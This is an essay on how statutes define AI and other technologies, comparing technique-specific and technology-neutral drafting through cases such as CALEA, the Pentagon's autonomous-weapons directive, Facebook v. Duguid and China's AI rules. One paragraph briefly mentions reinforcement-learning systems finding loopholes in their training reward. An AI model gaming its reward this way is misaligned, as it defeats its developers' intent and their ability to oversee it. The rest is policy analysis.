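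Schuett recommends combining the types to deal with the weaknesses of each. Schuett's example is a rule for police facial recognition systems built with supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Each added condition makes a rule more precise but also narrower. A police system that had learned from unlabelled photographs could identify people in a crowd and still fall outside the rule. Nevada's list of components and the four features in the export control had the same problem.

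It is also harder to tell which technique a system uses than the scores make it appear, because one program can be both a simple statistical approach and supervised learning. Schuett argues that a recruiting system based on the first would not pose the same risks as one based on the second. But Schuett defines supervised learning as learning a function from labelled pairs of inputs and outputs, and an employer does this when it fits a logistic regression to its past hiring decisions. The European Commission found the same overlap when it tried to separate regression from AI.

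Reinforcement learning shows how a law that names a technique can, over time, come to cover new systems or miss similar ones. Schuett suggests naming it because such systems can find loopholes in the reward they are trained to maximise, and gives examples from games, robotics and recommendations. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train leading chatbots, so a law that named it would now cover them without amendment. However, some developers train chatbots directly on people's preferences between answers, with no separate reward signal. Schuett's definition requires reward signals, so it could cover one chatbot but not another that behaves much the same.

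Schuett expects any definition of general intelligence to be too vague for rules about AGI, and proposes that such rules name capabilities that could lead to it. One is recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this definition covers a program that gets better at draughts by playing against itself. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is far more detailed, but METR and Anthropic could still disagree about when it was met.

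Some lawyers would avoid the choice by not mentioning AI at all. The closing chapter of the handbook by Adams and colleagues argues that discrimination, unsafe products and deception predate AI, so legislators can often target the harm directly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that technological forecasts are too unreliable to base laws on, that early laws invite biased enforcement and regulatory capture, and that the law "must not chase" technology.

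This advice works well for harms that a general law already covers, as discrimination law covers a biased hiring tool. It works much less well for duties that apply before anyone is harmed. If a legislature wants developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, it has to specify which developers and which models. A general law against killing people with a virus would apply too late.

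### The case for naming the technology

The law professor Paul Ohm made a detailed case against neutrality in Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010). He was writing about government surveillance, where Congress had begun to replace specific wording with neutral wording. He objected that a neutral law avoids omissions by covering things that nobody considered.

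In 1994, for instance, Congress passed CALEA, a law requiring telecommunications carriers to build their networks so that the government could tap them. The hearings were mostly about digital telephone switches, but Congress wrote the law in general terms. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended it to broadband providers and internet telephone services, over the objections of universities, libraries and privacy groups. A federal appeals court upheld the decision. By then, Ohm writes, the law had lost "its tether to the evidence Congress considered".

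A broad definition can also surprise people by how much it covers. The main US law against computer hacking defines a computer as a "high speed data processing device" of almost any kind. In 2005 a federal appeals court accepted that this covered every mobile phone and every iPod. The court saw no problem with that, and it may not be a problem in a law against hacking. But a law that required audits or licences would be expensive if its definition were that broad.

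Ohm argues that a law that names a technology has a built-in expiry date, which he calls a technology sunset. The US law on pen registers, devices that record whom someone calls, used to refer to "numbers dialed". That wording covered landlines, then cordless phones, then mobiles, without any action by Congress, but it did not clearly cover the internet. Ohm thinks the wording became outdated at the right time, because the shift to the internet was big enough to justify a new debate. A list of the web pages someone visits can reveal much more than a list of phone numbers.

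An ordinary end date may come too early or too late, because legislators have to guess how fast technology will change. But people know when it will arrive, which is a practical advantage over Ohm's version. Technology can change so much that a definition no longer fits it without anybody in government noticing, and officials twice renewed the satellite-image control unchanged after vision transformers appeared.

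Ohm also describes a case that should make people cautious about claims that a definition is out of date. A 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance treated messages sent by wire differently from those sent by radio. In 2007, officials who wanted wider powers told Congress that almost all transoceanic calls had gone by satellite in 1978 and had since moved to cable, so that a law meant to protect Americans was protecting foreign terrorists. Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, found the officials' claim exaggerated because, by his account, both satellites and cables had carried a lot of calls in 1978. Ohm did not establish which history was right.

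Legislators who name a technology have to decide how precisely to describe it. Ohm compares two laws about Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic. A 2001 provision referred to devices on "a packet-switched data network", which Ohm thinks was about right. A year later Congress required reports on "the DCS 1000 program", Carnivore's new name, or any later version. The FBI could have avoided that requirement by using a different product. Ohm's rule of thumb is to use wording one or two steps more general than the most specific description. By that standard, a better export control would have named software for training image-recognition models on pictures of the earth, without requiring a graphical interface or a convolutional network.

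The argument applies only partly to AI. Ohm accepts the risk that a specific law will lapse, because other rules would remain, above all the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Similarly, if a law on hiring software lapsed, discrimination law would still apply. Fewer other rules cover frontier models, mainly the ordinary law of negligence, which applies after the damage is done.

The incentives differ too. When a surveillance law doesn't cover a new technology, the government often has to ask Congress for clear authority, which prompts the debate Ohm wants. AI developers have no reason to ask for a new rule when the existing one doesn't cover a new kind of model. Somebody else has to notice the gap and persuade the legislature to act, probably against the industry's opposition.

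### Why wording of either kind comes apart from technology

Legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that any style of drafting can solve the problem. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she describes four difficulties that follow technological change. People may need a new law for something that was not possible before. They may be unsure how an old law applies. The old law may cover too much or too little. It may also no longer be justified because conditions have changed.

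The eight cases involve different kinds of difficulty. General-purpose models created a need for new duties, and lawyers could disagree about whether the export control covered networks that mix convolutional layers with a transformer. Nevada's definition left out cars without GPS. The phrase "stored program controlled" no longer served a purpose on the export lists once almost every machine fitted it. Only some of these difficulties are about definitions. The EU's legislators could not have worked out what to require of a chatbot's developer by changing the wording of a definition.

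Bennett Moses argues that neutral drafting can ensure fair treatment of existing technologies but fails when technology changes. This is presumably because drafters choose general words with particular machines in mind and can't test them on machines that nobody has built. Adams and colleagues recount that early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls over dedicated circuits. Officials later had trouble classifying networks that broke data into packets.

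She calls neutral drafting "ineffective" when technology changes, which is too strong as a general claim, since the Copyright Act's definition of a copy has worked for several new media. But her remedy fits the cases well: design a legal system that keeps treating technologies fairly as they evolve, which means paying attention to who revises the rules and how.

### The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon

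A definition by function lasted in US military policy. In November 2012, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". That autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest and helped set off the boom in deep learning. The methods for recognising a target changed almost completely soon afterwards.

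When the department reissued the directive in January 2023, it kept the definition nearly word for word. The main change was that "a human operator" became "an operator", which the new text defines as a person. The department also kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It added its new AI provisions to the directive's duties rather than to the definition, for example by requiring AI-enabled weapons to follow its ethical principles for AI. Both versions of the definition cover a drone that picks out tanks, whether it uses hand-written rules or a neural network.

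As in Nevada, the definition named a function so broad that it needed a list of exceptions. A sea mine arguably selects and attacks a ship without an operator, so the directive excludes mines by name. Since the 1980s, some warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and the directive exempts such defensive systems from its most demanding review if a person supervises them.

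The word "select" is also unclear in some cases. If an operator picks a particular group of tanks and the missile chooses which one to hit, the weapon is only semi-autonomous, because a person selected the group. If the operator launches it at any tank that may be in a valley, it is much less clear whether the operator or the missile selected the target. Better sensors let missiles search larger areas, while the wording of the definition stays the same.

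The directive shows that a definition can keep stable wording for ten years, but it provides little evidence that the definition would hold up against someone trying to get round it. The Defense Department wrote the directive, interprets it and can waive the senior review when it has an urgent military need. No company stands to gain millions of dollars by persuading a court to read the definition narrowly, and outsiders can rarely see which weapons went through the review.

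### A robocall law that the Supreme Court read narrowly

When Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, telemarketers used machines that dialled numbers at random or in sequence. These calls reached emergency lines and could tie up all of a business's phones at once. The Act restricted calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", defined as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. Callers later switched to software that dials from lists of customers' numbers.

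Noah Duguid kept getting text messages from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account, although he had no Facebook account. He sued, arguing that Facebook's system stored numbers and dialled them automatically. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Facebook. It held that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers, so a system that only texts numbers from a stored list is not an autodialer.

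The Court rejected Duguid's reading on practical as well as grammatical grounds. Under that reading, an ordinary smartphone could have counted as an autodialer, because it can store numbers and dial them automatically. The 1991 definition could therefore be read to cover either very little of the modern industry or nearly everyone with a smartphone.

Whether this was a gap depends on what Congress wanted to stop. The definition still covers the danger that random dialling poses to hospitals and emergency lines, though few callers now dial that way. If Congress wanted to spare people unwanted automatic messages, the definition had become much too narrow, especially for texts. Florida tried a broader version in 2021, restricting automated systems for "the selection or dialing" of numbers. After many lawsuits, its legislators narrowed the law in 2023 by changing "or" to "and".

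The federal law also restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", which describes what the person answering the phone hears. In February 2024, shortly after voters in New Hampshire received calls with a fake Joe Biden voice, the FCC ruled that the phrase covers AI-generated voices, so Congress did not have to change the law. The phrase has lasted much better than the statute's definition based on a machine's mechanism, even though the same people wrote both and the technology changed for thirty years under both.

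### China's habit of adding a new rule

China's internet regulator, working with other ministries, has instead written new rules for each kind of product as it becomes important.

| Subject | Date |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, which choose or rank what users see | In force March 2022 |
| "Deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, sound, video and virtual scenes | In force January 2023 |
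| Generative AI services for the public | In force August 2023 |
| Chatbots that imitate a human personality | Draft published December 2025 |

The regulator accepts that the wording of these rules may not last long. The measures on generative AI even have "interim" in their title. Nevada took two years to remove GPS from a definition, while the regulator finalized these measures about three months after the draft. A gap in the rules matters less if officials can fill it that quickly.

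China's rules mostly define their categories by what a service does for its users, so describing them as regulation by technique is only loosely accurate. The deep-synthesis rules mention deep learning and virtual reality as examples of the technology they cover. They also list question-and-answer dialogue, so they applied to services like ChatGPT seven months before the measures on generative AI took effect.

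The rules therefore tend to overlap more than they leave gaps. A company that offers a chatbot with a personality may have to register its algorithm under one set of rules, label its output under another and meet standards for training data under a third. The approach also depends on a regulator that can issue binding rules without a parliamentary vote. That makes the definitions easy to update but lets officials extend their authority with few outside checks, which is the danger Ohm saw in technology-neutral surveillance laws.

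### Stable words in the statute, details elsewhere

Most writers on neutrality recommend mixing neutral and specific rules. Koops proposes legislation on several levels, with open-ended wording in some places, concrete rules in others, and periodic evaluation. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard treat neutral and specific rules as two ways to make a law's content flexible, alongside choices about its form and how officials implement it. To distinguish a model from a system, Sun and colleagues pair a general description with a technical test for today's neural networks.

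A statute on hiring software might cover any computation that could change who gets the job. An agency would list practices that meet this test, such as a score that counts for a third of a candidate's total or a chatbot's summary that a recruiter reads in place of the application. The agency could add new practices as employers adopted them. The statute would still state the rule's purpose, and employers could check their practices against the list.

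Such a design leaves whoever writes the list to decide what the law covers. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, proposed a version for copyright in which authors would have rights in specific categories of technology, and an agency would decide whether a new technology was similar enough to belong to one. A reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, objects that administrators would face the same problems as judges and might be no better at solving them. The European Commission's attempt to say when regression counts as AI suggests that the objection is fair. But an agency, unlike a court, can correct a mistake without waiting for someone to bring a lawsuit.

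| Where the detail is | Who can change it | What limits them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statute | The legislature | Its calendar and its politics | State compute thresholds |
| Binding agency rules | The agency | The statute's words and the courts | New York City's hiring rule |
| Non-binding guidance | The agency, quickly | Courts can ignore it | EU guidelines on AI systems |
| A private standard | The standards body | The law can fix the edition | Nevada's use of SAE J3016 |
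| A company's own document | The company | A duty to publish changes and reasons | Safety frameworks under SB 53 |

Since the *Loper Bright* decision, a US agency's power to redefine a term has depended heavily on whether Congress granted it in the statute. CALEA gave the FCC power to extend the definition of a carrier, and its extension to broadband survived in court. The robocall law gave it no comparable power to extend the definition of an autodialer. From 2003 the FCC said that software dialling from lists could count as one, but the Supreme Court's reading in *Duguid* prevailed. The FCC's ruling on AI voices is also less secure than it was in 2024, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the robocall law.

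An agency with clear power can also use it to narrow a law, as New York City's department did when it wrote the hiring rule. A law could prevent this by letting the agency add to the list but requiring a legislative vote to remove anything. The EU's 2021 proposal came close to this for techniques, since it let the Commission add only techniques similar to those already listed.

However, a rule that can only grow can come to cover too much. Officials have repeatedly had to raise the speed above which computers need an export licence, and if each increase had required a new act of Congress, ordinary laptops might have needed a licence. Allowing only additions makes more sense for a list of harmful practices, where an outdated entry does little damage, than for a technical threshold that ordinary products will eventually reach. The agency needs the power to raise or lower such a threshold, and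 people on both sides need a chance to object before it does.
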